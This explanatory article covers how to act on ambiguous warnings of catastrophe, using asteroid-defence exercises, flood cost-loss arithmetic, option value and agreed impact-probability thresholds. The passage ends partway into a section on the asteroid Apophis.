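# Acting on an unclear warning of catastrophe: false alarms, missed chances and when to commit

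## Two ways to be wrong when a warning is unclear

People often learn of a possible catastrophe before they can tell whether it will happen. For example, a volcano begins to shake, doctors find a new virus in a few dozen patients, or astronomers discover an asteroid that may hit the Earth. Each of these is an *ambiguous warning*, meaning evidence that a catastrophe may be coming, but with a substantial chance that it is not. Whoever receives the warning can act at once and risk spending heavily on a catastrophe that was never going to happen, or wait for better evidence and risk starting too late.

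In 2024, space agencies rehearsed their response to an unclear warning about an invented asteroid, 2024 PDC25. The exercise was for the 2025 Planetary Defense Conference, a meeting of asteroid-impact specialists. In the opening notice, the International Asteroid Warning Network's *Potential for Impact of Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 PDC25* (2024), astronomers estimated that the asteroid was most likely 90 to 160 metres across and gave it a 1.6% chance of striking the Earth on 24 April 2041. An impact would probably do blast damage up to 110 kilometres away. By early October the chance of impact had risen to 10%, according to *Overall Results of the SMPAG Work Package on Mission Scenarios* (Cano, Barbee and colleagues, 2025), which describes how the agencies planned a response.

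With a 10% chance of impact, the asteroid would probably miss, but the planners assumed they would need at least three years to design, build and launch a probe that could fly past it, and at least five for one that could stay beside it. The earlier a spacecraft pushes an asteroid, the smaller the push needs to be. So they had to decide that autumn whether to start work on spacecraft that would probably not be needed.

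### The four outcomes

The agencies may or may not act in time, and the asteroid may or may not be on course to hit. That makes four possible outcomes, and any unclear warning has the same four.

| | The catastrophe is coming | The catastrophe is not coming |
|---|---|---|
| **Act in time** | The response prevents or reduces the harm | False alarm |
| **Do not act in time** | Miss | Nothing happens, and nobody has paid for a response |

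A *false alarm* is a response to a catastrophe that would not have happened. In everyday speech the phrase covers any warning of something that doesn't happen, but here it applies only if somebody acted on the warning. A *miss* is a catastrophe that happens without a response that could have prevented or reduced it. A catastrophe that nobody could have prevented or reduced does not count as a miss.

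Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues (2015), in *Forecast-based financing*, use the same table to argue that aid organisations should release money on the strength of weather forecasts, and give real examples of both errors. In 1995 the Netherlands evacuated about 200,000 people, but the dykes held. The 2011 famine in southern Somalia followed eleven months of early warnings, including a specific famine warning three months ahead. For several of those months donors had covered only 47% of the humanitarian appeal. Within two months of the famine declaration they had given more than the full original request, but by then conditions had worsened so much that the appeal had to nearly double.

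Acting on weaker evidence leads to fewer misses but more false alarms. Only better evidence or a faster response reduces both. *Towards forecast-based humanitarian decisions* points out that the two errors are hard to weigh against each other, since people may die because of a miss, while a false alarm mostly costs money. False alarms can also bring more blame than misses. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues describe officials who will not act without complete certainty because others hold them culpable if they act and the hazard fails to appear, while often nobody has a clear duty to act on a warning.

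One remedy for this is a *trigger*, a condition fixed in advance, often a probability, at which a stated action starts. The Anticipation Hub, an information platform for organisations that try to act before disasters, describes how some of them use forecasts and risk data to set a threshold for each region, so that money is released automatically once a forecast crosses it. The debate over how much risk justifies the expense then happens before a threat appears, and an official who acts at the trigger is following a rule that others have agreed. Where to set the threshold depends chiefly on what the action costs and how much loss it would prevent.

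### Why the deadline can come before certainty

Every response has a *commitment deadline*, the last date on which someone can start it and still have it work. Waiting keeps the choice open until that date, but after it, waiting has the same effect as deciding not to act, even if nobody meant to decide.

The time needed to build, train, ship or evacuate sets the deadline for acting, but it doesn't determine when the threat becomes certain. In the exercise, that date depended on the orbits of the Earth and the asteroid, 2024 PDC25. Astronomers could observe the asteroid until the middle of December 2024 and then not again until August 2025, and no amount of money could have made it visible from the Earth in between. Simulations showed that if the asteroid was going to hit, the calculated probability of impact would probably reach 40% by the end of 2024 and 100% only in August 2025. The probe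 that the agencies later launched in the exercise left at the end of September 2027 and required three years of preparation, so work had to begin around the start of October 2024, about ten months before anyone could know whether the asteroid would hit.

American officials met a similar gap in April 2024, in an exercise that NASA ran with the Federal Emergency Management Agency. This asteroid had a 72% chance of hitting in July 2038, and telescopes would not see it again for seven months. NASA's *Planetary Defense Interagency Tabletop Exercise 5 After-Action Report* (2024) records the three courses that the participants put to senior leaders:

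- wait for the new observations in November 2024;
- start a flyby probe at once, for roughly $200–400 million;
- start a larger probe that would stay with the asteroid, for $800 million to $1 billion, and decide later whether to equip it to deflect the asteroid as well.

On the usual three-year schedule, work on the flyby probe had to start by September 2024 to meet the launch planned for September 2027. The telescopes would not have been available again until two months after that deadline. Later launches were possible, but each would have left the engineers less time to use the probe's findings in designing a spacecraft to deflect the asteroid.

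The senior leaders nonetheless predicted that Congress would be unlikely to pay for a probe until the probability of impact rose from 72% to 100%. "Congress will tell us to wait", one participant said anonymously, in a comment from the report quoted by Courthouse News. NASA concluded that briefings should show when leaders must decide on each mission to keep it possible, and roughly what each decision would cost. It also wanted criteria for declaring an option no longer possible, which would stop people from discussing a mission after its deadline had passed.

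The gap affects evacuation as well as spacecraft. The *Natural Impact After Action Report*, on another asteroid exercise, found that local authorities need so much time to plan and carry out an evacuation that they must decide before the best information exists.

People can sometimes narrow the gap by moving the deadline later or by getting evidence sooner. Spider's Web's *Europa chce sondy na czarną godzinę. Ma nas uratować* (2026) reports that the European Space Agency wants a small probe that engineers could build in a few months, with a demonstrator by 2030. A shorter build moves the deadline later. A probe can also gather evidence. According to *A Mission to Demonstrate Rapid-Response Flyby Reconnaissance for Planetary Defense* (2025), a flyby would determine whether an asteroid will hit, and would probably locate the impact site to within about 100 kilometres. But a probe sent to gather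 evidence has its own commitment deadline, and whoever orders it must decide using the evidence they already have.

### Good decisions and good outcomes

Suppose the agencies start work when the chance of impact is 10%, and the asteroid misses. That is a false alarm, but it doesn't mean they decided badly. If they responded to ten such asteroids, they should expect about nine false alarms, so even if responding at 10% is the right policy, it will look wrong about nine times in ten. An agency that ignored all ten warnings would look prudent just as often, but it should expect to be unprepared for about one impact.

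The quality of a decision therefore depends on what the decider knew or could easily have found out at the time, the downsides of each option, and how much harm was at stake. The outcome is a poor guide to that quality because it also depends on luck, which can turn a sound decision into a false alarm or let a reckless one avoid disaster.

People find it hard to judge a decision separately from its outcome. In *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023) repeated a well-known 1988 experiment with 692 participants instead of the original 20. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. An operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. In some versions his physician decided to go ahead, and in others the man did. Some participants were then told that the operation had succeeded,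 and others that it had failed. They rated the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The physician's decision received an average rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a failure, and the patient's decision received 1.76 and 0.90, even though the facts available beforehand were the same.

Most participants saw nothing wrong with this. When asked whether the outcome should count in judging the decision, their average answers were above 4 on a five-point scale. Yet even those who said it should not count rated the decision higher after success than after failure, by 0.64 standard deviations. An outcome can be informative to someone who doesn't know what the decider knew, but these participants had every relevant fact, including the 8%, and the outcome still affected their ratings. A medical vignette is, however, very different from a government facing a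 possible disaster.

Outcomes are more informative when there are many of them. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues cite a British service that issued 36 advisories of surface-water flooding, of which 9 preceded a flood in the areas studied. Someone who acted on every advisory would have acted in vain three times out of four, and an emergency planner can use that figure to decide which precautions are worth taking every time. Catastrophes are too rare to provide such a record. We can learn almost nothing from a single asteroid's miss about whether 10% was the right estimate, let alone whether the response was wise.

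People may mistake a forecast of higher risk for a definite prediction. In southern Africa, farmers planted less because forecasters expected the El Niño of 1998 to bring drought. The drought did not come, and the backlash showed that many people had misread the forecast in this way.

### Why it is hard to prove that prevention worked

Evacuating a town does not change whether the river floods it, so everyone can see afterwards whether the people who left would have been in danger. But a response that removes the hazard also removes the evidence that it was needed. If a town chlorinates a suspect well and nobody falls ill, the chlorine may have saved dozens of people, or the water may have been clean all along. Critics can then cite the absence of illness as proof that the town wasted its money. Some writers use the term "preparedness paradox" for the way a precaution appears less necessary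 the better it works.

An official who acted for no good reason can also point to the absence of a catastrophe and claim success. So that absence alone doesn't show which of the two cases in the table's top row occurred. To find out, investigators need to estimate what would have happened without the response. They can measure the hazard directly, for example by testing water drawn from the well before anyone treated it, or compare the town with similar towns that did nothing. But samples can be unrepresentative, and no two towns are quite alike.

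Asteroids are among the easiest cases for proving that an intervention worked, because astronomers can use the laws of motion to calculate where an undisturbed asteroid would have gone. But the proof still costs money, because an accurate check on any deflection requires a spacecraft stationed at the asteroid, as Cano and colleagues note. If the agencies pushed the asteroid before astronomers had determined its course, and had no spacecraft there to measure the push, they might have trouble showing that they had prevented an impact.

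### Smaller moves

There are usually options between the full response and doing nothing. Three kinds of partial step matter most, and a step can be of more than one kind.

A *staged move* is a first step that takes few resources compared with the full response and keeps that response possible. For example, a homeowner who finds a crack that may mean the foundations are sinking can pay an engineer to plan the repair before deciding whether to go ahead with it.

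A *reversible move* is a step that people can undo with acceptable losses if the threat proves unreal, like carrying the furniture upstairs when the river may flood. Judging whether the losses are acceptable means counting everything the step disrupts, including the wages that evacuees do not get back when they return home.

A *no-regret move* is worth making even if the threat turns out not to be real. For example, clearing blocked gutters before a forecast storm is worthwhile because they needed clearing anyway. These moves are the easiest to justify, but they are rarely enough by themselves, because few things worth doing anyway would also stop a catastrophe.

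In the 2024 exercise, the agencies chose to proceed in stages. Designing a spacecraft costs much less than building it, and design would take one of the flyby probe project's three years. In October 2024, when the estimated chance of impact was 10%, the planners recommended starting design as soon as possible. This delayed the decision about the expensive building phases until October 2025, two months after telescope observations would have shown whether the asteroid was going to hit, and still allowed a launch in September 2027. If the asteroid had turned out to be harmless, the agencies would have lost less than a year of design work.

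The same method worked less well for the spacecraft meant to deflect the asteroid. Their design took two years, so the decision to build came in September 2026, when participants in the exercise knew that the asteroid would hit but not how heavy it was. The flyby in April 2028 narrowed the diameter to between 147 and 155 metres, but the mass could still be anywhere from 2 to 7 million tonnes. The engineers had to commit to a design that they could still adjust for masses differing by more than a factor of three.

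## How to set the probability at which to act

In the 2024 exercise, the planners recommended starting work on a spacecraft when the chance of impact was 10%. When the only options are acting and doing nothing, a short calculation shows whether a given probability is high enough to justify acting.

### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a river may flood a town and do £1 million of damage. A temporary barrier would cost £50,000 and prevent 80% of the damage. In thousands of pounds, the loss *L* is 1,000 and the cost of acting *C* is 50. The share of the loss that acting prevents, *e*, is 0.8, and the probability of a flood is *p*.

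If the town does nothing, it loses 1,000 when the flood comes and nothing when it doesn't, so over many such warnings it loses 1,000*p* on average. If it puts up the barrier, it pays 50 every time and still suffers 200 of damage whenever the flood comes, an average of 50 + 200*p*. Acting is cheaper when

50 + 200*p* < 1,000*p*, so 50 < 800*p*, so *p* > 6.25%.

The town should act when the probability of flooding, *p*, is greater than *C*/(*eL*), the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent. This threshold is called the *cost-loss ratio*. The barrier costs more on average than doing nothing when the chance of flooding is 5% (60 against 50), but less when it is 10% (70 against 100).

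The rule comes from work on weather forecasts. Richardson's *Predictability and economic value*, a paper from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, traces it to a 1922 article by Anders Ångström on weather warnings. *GenCast* (2023), which describes an AI weather model, credits Thompson (1952) and Murphy (1977), and uses the rule to measure what the model's forecasts are worth to people with different costs and losses. In the simplest version, acting prevents the whole loss and the trigger is *C*/*L*. *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts* (Zhu, Toth and colleagues, 2001) divides the cost by only the part of the loss that people can prevent, which is equivalent to *C*/(*eL*). It also notes that the forecasts have to be reliable, meaning that events given a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time.

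Real cost-loss ratios are often low. Richardson lists estimates of 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards and 0.125 for gritting roads in winter. On these figures, a raisin producer should act once the chance of bad weather reaches 3%, while a road crew should wait until it reaches 12.5%. A forecaster who picks one threshold for everybody will therefore serve some people badly. Richardson examined a yes-or-no forecast, made five days ahead, of whether more than a millimetre of rain would fall in a day. It was no use to anyone with a ratio below about 0.2 or above 0.6, whereas probability forecasts helped a much wider range of people.

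People who plan for catastrophes usually have very low ratios, because the losses are so much larger than the cost of precautions. They are therefore among those who lose most when experts give a plain yes or no instead of a probability. *Bayesian sequential decision-making for adaptive early warning of bridge failure risk* (2026) likewise reports that a bridge collapse usually costs far more than closing the bridge to traffic, so its method triggers warnings while the risk of failure is still fairly low. The paper adds that its threshold holds only for the costs it assumes, which vary by region.

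### What changes if the town can wait

The calculation so far compares acting now with never acting. Suppose instead that the town will know for certain tomorrow whether the flood is coming. A barrier put up tomorrow would still cost 50, but with less time to build it, it would prevent only half the damage.

If the town waits and no flood is coming, it pays nothing. If a flood is coming, it pays 50 for the barrier and suffers 500 of damage. Waiting therefore costs 550*p* on average, and acting now is cheaper only when

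50 + 200*p* < 550*p*, so 50 < 350*p*, so *p* > 14.3%.

Being able to wait for more information has more than doubled the probability at which to act. At a 10% chance of flooding, acting now is still better than doing nothing, but waiting is better than both, at an average cost of 55.

The trigger depends heavily on how well late action works. If a barrier put up tomorrow would prevent no damage, the town would not build it, so waiting would cost 1,000*p*, the same as doing nothing, and the trigger would fall back to 6.25%. If the late barrier prevented 65% of the damage, the trigger would be 25%. If it worked as well as the early one, the town would have no reason to act before it was certain. Late action usually becomes less effective as the commitment deadline approaches, so a probability too low to justify acting on Monday may be high enough on Thursday, even without new evidence.

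Earthquake alerts involve the same choice, made within seconds. *False alarms may be a necessary part of earthquake early warnings*, in Science News, describes a hypothetical case in which an alert sent soon after the rock starts to break could give people as much as 48 seconds before light shaking arrives, but some such alerts would be false. Waiting until the earthquake's size is clearer would leave them 8 seconds. The later alert is useless to someone who needs 20 seconds to reach safety, so for them the alert should go out at the lower probability.

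### Paying a little to keep the choice open

Now suppose the town can make a staged move by paying 5 today to bring the parts of the barrier to the riverbank. If it learns tomorrow that the flood is coming, it can finish the barrier in time to prevent the full 80% of the damage. The town pays 5 whatever happens, and if the flood comes it pays another 50 and suffers 200 of damage, so the average cost is 5 + 250*p*.

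Moving the parts is cheaper than simply waiting when

5 + 250*p* < 550*p*, so 5 < 300*p*, so *p* > 1.7%.

It is cheaper than putting the barrier up at once when

5 + 250*p* < 50 + 200*p*, so 50*p* < 45, so *p* < 90%.

The staged move is therefore the best choice for every probability between about 1.7% and 90%. The average costs at four probabilities, in thousands of pounds, are:

| Chance of flood | Do nothing | Act now | Wait until tomorrow | Pay 5 now, decide tomorrow |
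|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 52 | 5.5 | 7.5 |
| 10% | 100 | 70 | 55 | 30 |
| 20% | 200 | 90 | 110 | 55 |
| 95% | 950 | 240 | 522.5 | 242.5 |

The range is so wide partly because the example assumes that tomorrow's information will be perfect. Suppose it is wrong one time in ten, whether or not a flood is coming. The town would then be unprotected in one flood in ten, and would finish the barrier needlessly one time in ten when no flood was coming. The average cost of the staged move would rise to 10 + 320*p*. It would be the best choice only if the probability of a flood were between about 1.9% and 33%, and above that the town should put up the barrier at once. Expecting poor information tomorrow is therefore a reason to act today, although people more often cite uncertainty as a reason to wait.

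The example also assumes that the town loses only the price of the barrier in a false alarm, not people's trust in later warnings. Roulston and Smith, in *The boy who cried wolf*, rewrite the fable as a cost-loss problem in which the villagers incur a cost *C* each time they run to help and lose part of the flock if they stay away when the wolf comes. They suggest that the boy's mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were. If each false alarm did additional harm worth 20 by making people ignore later warnings, acting now would cost 70 + 180*p*, and the probability at which to act now instead of waiting would rise from 14.3% to 18.9%. Researchers have studied whether false tornado warnings make people lose trust in this way.

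### Option value and the two kinds of irreversibility

If the town doesn't move the parts, its best choice at a 10% chance of flooding is to wait, at an average cost of 55. If it could have a fully effective barrier tomorrow without paying anything today, its average cost would be 25. It should therefore be willing to pay up to 30 to keep that possibility open, and the staged move costs only 5. The 30 is the *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known.

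Economists developed the idea to decide whether to build on wild land. The classic papers are Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and Henry's *Option Values in the Economics of Irreplaceable Assets* (1974). Suppose a valley would be worth 60 with a dam. Left wild, it will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100, with equal chances, and people will know which in ten years. The wild valley is worth 50 on average, so comparing averages favors building the dam now. But if people wait ten years, they can keep the valley wild if it is worth 100 and build the dam if it is worth 0. The average of 100 and 60 is 80, which is 20 more than the dam is worth now, so waiting is better as long as the delay costs less than 20.

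The OECD defines this *quasi-option value* as the value of the information gained by putting off an irreversible commitment. Hanemann (1985) points out in *Quasi-Option Value* that in Arrow and Fisher's version the information arrives with time, whether or not anyone builds. When people can get the information only by acting, they learn nothing by waiting and lose the main reason to delay. For example, an astronomer can learn more about an asteroid's orbit by waiting for it to come back into view, but a close look at its surface requires a probe.

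In the valley, the irreversible step was also the harmful one, so the argument favoured leaving nature alone. With many catastrophes, the precaution is hard to undo too. *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities* (Kolstad, 1996) analyses this conflict for pollution that builds up over time, such as greenhouse gases. People who expect to learn more may want to emit less today, because the damage could be permanent. But they may also want to hold back from buying pollution controls, because they cannot get the money back if the damage turns out to be small.

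Both kinds of irreversibility affect the town's trigger. If the town can't prevent any of the flood damage after today, the trigger falls from 14.3% to 6.25%. The town's spending on the barrier is also irreversible, since it gets none of the 50 back after a false alarm. If it could sell the materials for 25 whenever the flood didn't come, acting now would cost 25 + 225*p* and the trigger would fall to 7.7% instead. To apply the idea of option value properly, the town has to ask both how much of the harm would be permanent and how much of the spending it could recover, because someone who considers only one of these can use option value to argue for either acting now or waiting.

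In *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) ask whether the prospect of better science should make a society act earlier or later against a risk that grows with use of a harmful product. Delay lets people match their effort to the danger once they understand it, which the paper calls "learn then act". But people who plan to adjust later also face a more variable future, and a cautious person prepares for that by making sacrifices today. For this caution to outweigh the benefit of waiting in the model, a person's prudence must be more than twice their absolute risk aversion. Prudence measures how strongly people save when their future income becomes less certain.

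Under the standard assumption that people react in the same way to a given percentage loss whether they are rich or poor, the condition holds only if their coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1. A strong dislike of risk therefore does not automatically favour early action, because it makes the condition fail. Gollier and colleagues call their conditions "quite restrictive but plausible". *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper on investment under uncertainty, finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had generally recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another. Economic theory therefore gives no general answer about whether to act before or after learning, so each case has to be calculated separately.

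### Why most alarms for a rare hazard are false

The *p* in these calculations is the probability of catastrophe given all the evidence, including any alarm. For a rare hazard, that probability can be low even after an alarm from a good detector.

Suppose a flood detector operates on 10,000 occasions, and floods follow 100 of them. The detector raises an alarm before 90 of the floods. It also raises one on 5% of the 9,900 occasions when no flood comes, which makes 495 false alarms. Although the detector catches 90% of floods, only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are correct, because there are so many more occasions without a flood than with one.

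If the town cannot wait, its trigger is a 6.25% chance of a flood. An alarm means a 15% chance, so the town should act on it, though a mayor who had lived through those 495 false alarms might well demand stronger evidence. Acting on all 585 alarms would cost 29,250 for barriers, including 24,750 for the false alarms. The town would also suffer 18,000 of damage in the floods it had prepared for and 10,000 in the ten that the detector missed, for a total of 57,250. Ignoring every alarm would cost 100,000.

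If floods followed only 10 of the 10,000 occasions, the same detector would give about 9 correct alarms and 500 false ones, so the chance of a flood after an alarm would be only 1.8%. Acting fully on every alarm would cost about 28,000, against 10,000 for ignoring them all, so the town should not put up the barrier. If the town could wait a day to find out for certain whether a flood was coming, a 1.8% chance would be just enough to justify moving the barrier's parts to the riverbank.

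Robert Matthews, a visiting professor of statistics, gives a medical example of the same arithmetic in *A statistical fallacy of seismic importance* (2025). Of 1,000 women who go for routine breast screening, about 5 have cancer. A test that detects 85% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy women will find about 4 of the 5 and give about 100 false positives, so only about 4% of the women with a positive result have cancer. Yet a positive result multiplies the odds of cancer by 8.5, and further tests can multiply them again. A 4% chance would be a poor reason to operate, but it is a good reason to do another test, which is a small burden by comparison.

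Matthews also uses the calculation to argue that predicting major earthquakes in time to evacuate was never realistic. The chance of one striking a given city in a given week is far below 1%. Even if some sign appeared before every major earthquake, most alarms would be false unless the chance of seeing the sign in an ordinary week was even lower than that.

An alarm that is probably false can still be worth acting on, as with the flood detector, but evacuating a city is so expensive that Matthews is probably right about earthquakes. If the weekly chance of an earthquake were 1 in 10,000 and the sign also appeared in 1% of quiet weeks, people would evacuate needlessly about a hundred times for each real earthquake. The famous apparent success is the evacuation of Haicheng, China, in February 1975. A magnitude 7.3 earthquake struck the next day and killed only about 2,000 of more than a million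 people. Matthews attributes this to gut feeling, local decisions and luck, and notes that several false alarms came first. The following year, an earthquake killed at least 240,000 people in Tangshan, where there had been no such signs.

Builders can act on a much lower weekly probability, because a strong building gives protection for decades. Matthews points to the magnitude 8.8 earthquake in Chile in February 2010, which killed fewer than 600 people, partly because the country had prepared. A far weaker earthquake in Haiti a few weeks earlier had killed well over 100,000. The two countries also differ in wealth and housing, so it is hard to say how much of that gap came from earthquake planning.

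### Where the rule is hardest to apply

Weather forecasters can check their probabilities against thousands of past forecasts. In an example from Zhu and colleagues, an event happens only 40% of the time when half of a forecaster's computer simulations predict it, so the forecaster can correct the probability to 40%. Catastrophes are too rare for such corrections, and experts may give very different probabilities for the same threat.

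People often don't need to agree on the probability. If one hydrologist puts the chance of a flood at 3% and another at 60%, both should favour moving the barrier parts, because this staged move is best at both probabilities. If the only choice is between building now and doing nothing, they disagree about what to do, but the town can still average their estimates. Giving each equal weight makes the chance 31.5%, well above the 6.25% needed to justify building. However, how much weight each expert deserves can be as contentious as the probability itself. Gollier and Treich, in *Precautionary principle*, note that a dislike of unknown odds, which economists call ambiguity aversion, may also justify precaution, but warn that interested parties can exploit a lack of evidence. Some decision rules avoid probabilities altogether, but they ignore whatever people do know about them.

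*L* is also hard to put a number on. Zhu and colleagues concede that no sum of money can express a loss of life, but officials who refuse to name a price still reveal one by their choices. To make the choice clearer for volcanoes, Woo (2008) suggests asking what proportion of evacuees would owe their lives to the evacuation. Suppose an eruption has a 5% chance of happening and would kill a fifth of the people who stayed. On average, 1% of evacuees would then owe their lives to the order to leave. If evacuation costs £2,000 a person, the government is paying £200,000 for each life it expects to save, and officials can ask whether they would pay as much to save a life on the roads. In *Probabilistic eruption forecasting and the call for an evacuation*, Marzocchi and Woo (2007) say that a few individuals usually make the decision subjectively, with little quantitative help, and propose combining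 eruption probabilities with this sort of cost-benefit analysis. Marzocchi and Woo (2009) extend the approach to early preparations for a volcanic crisis.

Richardson describes a method that needs no prices. An adviser asks the decision-maker to choose between paying for full protection and taking a gamble. The gamble carries a stated probability of the worst outcome; otherwise, nothing bad happens and nobody pays. The adviser varies the probability until the person finds the two options equally acceptable, and that probability becomes the trigger for acting. Richardson thinks most people are probably risk-averse, and risk-averse people will choose a trigger below the simple cost-loss ratio.

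These methods work less well for the very largest losses. If the flood did a thousand times as much damage and the barrier cost the same, the town's trigger would be about 1 in 16,000. No expert can reliably distinguish a 1 in 16,000 chance of an unprecedented event from a 1 in 160,000 chance, so the rule gives little guidance on whether to act. Treating the loss as infinite makes things worse, because any chance of it, however small, would then justify any expense, including money needed to prevent another catastrophe. The sensible course is to compare what the same money would achieve against different threats, and to start with cheap steps that would improve the estimates.

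The rule also adds up everyone's losses and gains as if they belonged to one person. But a farmer may lose a harvest in an evacuation that mainly protects people in the city. If the city gains more than the farmer loses, it can compensate the farmer and still be better off. This solves the problem only if the city actually pays, and the farmer can rely more on a promise made before the emergency than on one made afterwards.

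Nobody can force countries to pay for precautions that benefit them. Gollier and Treich (2003) argue that precautionary policies are unlikely to emerge in a competitive economy or against global pollution. The flood example shows one reason. Suppose ten countries would share the loss of 1,000 equally, but one of them would have to pay the whole cost of 50. Acting would save that country only 80, so it would wait until the chance of catastrophe reached 62.5%, ten times the trigger for the group. If all ten split the cost, each would pay 5 to save 80 and would want to act at 6.25%. The countries therefore need to agree on how to split the cost as well as on the probability at which to act. With asteroids, they have so far agreed on probabilities, including thresholds of 1% and 10%.

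## Agreed probability thresholds for asteroid threats

Two international bodies agreed those thresholds. The International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) links observatories and space institutions that find and track asteroids and calculate whether they might hit the Earth. The Space Mission Planning Advisory Group (SMPAG) brings space agencies together to plan what spacecraft could do about a threatening asteroid. Both bodies began in 2014, after the UN General Assembly welcomed proposals for an international response. Their *Status report by the International Asteroid Warning Network* (2017) lists eight signatories to IAWN, including an amateur observer in Britain, and 15 agencies in SMPAG.

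Neither body can make a government act. IAWN can warn a country but can't order an evacuation. SMPAG can recommend a mission, but national governments decide whether to pay for it and launch it. Some participants in the American exercise of April 2024 mistakenly thought SMPAG would choose the mission, and NASA afterwards recommended explaining SMPAG's role more widely.

### The three criteria

SMPAG accepted three criteria in Vienna on 1 February 2017:

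| Action | Chance of impact | Time until impact | Size of asteroid |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAWN issues a warning | Above 1% | No limit | Over 10 metres |
| Authorities start preparing on the ground | Above 10% | Within 20 years | Over 20 metres |
| SMPAG starts planning missions | Above 1% | Within 50 years | Over 50 metres |

SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* ("NEO" stands for near-Earth object) describes the 1% figure as a compromise between being too alarmist and warning too late, and as a number that governments and individuals can understand. About 99 of every 100 asteroids that just reach 1% should miss, which is tolerable because a warning takes very few resources. IAWN did not issue its first warning until January 2025, according to Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold*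 (2026).

Agencies start planning space missions at a 1% probability of impact, while authorities on the ground wait for 10%. A spacecraft costs far more than an evacuation plan, but agencies must commit to it much earlier because it takes years to build and then has to reach the asteroid. Planners on the ground also need to know roughly where the asteroid might land. SMPAG expects that by the time the probability reaches 10%, astronomers will be able to work out a "risk corridor", the strip of the Earth's surface that contains the possible impact points.

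The 20-metre limit for ground preparation reflects an event in February 2013, when an asteroid about 18 metres across exploded near the Russian city of Chelyabinsk. The blast broke windows across the city and injured about 1,500 people, many of whom had gone to the window to look at the flash.

Astronomers usually have to estimate an asteroid's size from its brightness, and a large dark asteroid can look as bright as a small pale one. For the 50-metre criterion, SMPAG therefore uses a brightness limit that assumes the asteroid reflects only 3% of the light that falls on it. An asteroid about 22 metres across that reflected 14% would look just as bright. The limit will trigger mission planning for some asteroids too small to justify a mission, but it will miss fewer large dark ones.

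Astronomers had already identified and dismissed several threats before the group agreed its criteria. In 2011 they calculated that asteroid 2011 AG5 might hit the Earth in 2040, but they had ruled this out by the end of 2012. Another asteroid, 2007 VK184, stayed on the list of possible threats for more than six years because nobody could observe it between January 2008 and March 2014.

### When the United States would consider a mission

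The SMPAG criteria cover when agencies should start planning, but not when they should launch. The United States went further in January 2021, when the National Science and Technology Council, which coordinates science policy across the government, set out benchmarks in its *Report on Near-Earth Object Impact Threat Emergency Protocols*.

It recommends considering a reconnaissance mission, which would send a spacecraft to study the asteroid, whenever a threat meets the SMPAG criteria for mission planning and there is enough time to fly the mission. That will probably take more than three years. For a mission to prevent the impact, the chance of impact must be above 10%, with the impact due within 50 years, and all of these conditions must hold:

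- prevention is technically feasible;
- the mission is much more likely to reduce the chance of impact than to increase it;
- waiting for a more certain prediction would substantially reduce the chance of success.

The impact must also be likely either to kill about 100 or more people in the United States even after evacuation, or to cost the country more than the mission would. The Council thinks a 50-metre asteroid would qualify if it was heading for a populated part of the United States, a 140-metre one if it was heading for North America, and a 300-metre one wherever it was heading. It sets no benchmarks for asteroids that would do comparable damage only in other countries, and recommends consulting international partners about those.

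The condition about waiting allows for option value, since it holds only when the commitment deadline is close.

The Council set a lower threshold for reconnaissance partly because such a mission would have scientific value even if the asteroid missed. The United States already sends spacecraft to asteroids for research, and the government could redirect money from similar missions. Reconnaissance is therefore close to being a no-regret move, but perhaps not quite one. *A Mission to Demonstrate Rapid-Response Flyby Reconnaissance for Planetary Defense* quotes a saying among specialists that "you don't pick the asteroid - the asteroid picks you", meaning that the dangerous asteroid may not be the one that scientists would have chosen to visit.

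### What the costs imply

These thresholds can be compared with the cost-loss rule using the Council's estimates. The Council estimates that a mission to prevent an impact would cost roughly $400–800 million. For comparison, it puts the damage from Hurricane Harvey in 2017 at $125 billion.

Suppose an asteroid would do $125 billion of damage if it hit the Earth, and an $800 million mission would certainly stop it. The cost-loss ratio is 0.8/125, or 0.64%. If the mission had only an even chance of working, the ratio would be about 1.3%. Both figures are far below the American threshold of 10%. The Chelyabinsk asteroid did about $33 million of damage, so even a $400 million mission to stop a similar one would not be worth its cost if the impact were certain. The Council reaches the same conclusion.

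The right threshold might be closer to 10%. Most of the Earth is ocean or thinly populated land, so the chance of hitting a city is lower than the chance of impact. If an impact would do $125 billion of damage at a tenth of the possible impact points and none at the rest, the average loss would be $12.5 billion and the ratio would rise to 6.4%. Deflecting the asteroid may also take more than one spacecraft. In the April 2024 exercise, participants didn't know whether they would need one or twelve. Twelve at $800 million each would cost $9.6 billion, which gives a ratio of 7.7% even if the asteroid were heading for a city.

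The possibility of learning more would normally be another reason for a higher threshold, but the American benchmarks already cover that with a separate condition. So if the last chance to launch comes when the probability of impact is 5%, and most possible impact points are in densely populated areas, the 10% minimum could rule out a mission that was well worth its cost.

The 1% threshold for reconnaissance is easier to defend. The Council estimates that a small spacecraft would cost about $70 million, plus up to $90 million for a rocket of its own. At a 1% chance of impact, spending $160 million makes sense if the information would reduce the damage from a real impact by at least $16 billion on average. If the scientific results were worth $100 million, the information would need to prevent only $6 billion in damage to justify the remaining $60 million. A probe could plausibly do that by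 showing engineers how hard they need to push the asteroid. But the $70 million figure comes from a design study, and the flyby probe in the 2024 exercise cost $200 million to $400 million. At $400 million, the information would have to prevent $40 billion in damage, or less if the scientific results had value.

### Apophis and the problem of keyholes

Even 1% may be too high a threshold for some orbits. Schweickart, Chapman and colleagues argued this in *Threat Mitigation* (2006) for Apophis, an asteroid found in 2004 that seemed at the time to have a small chance of hitting the Earth in 2036.

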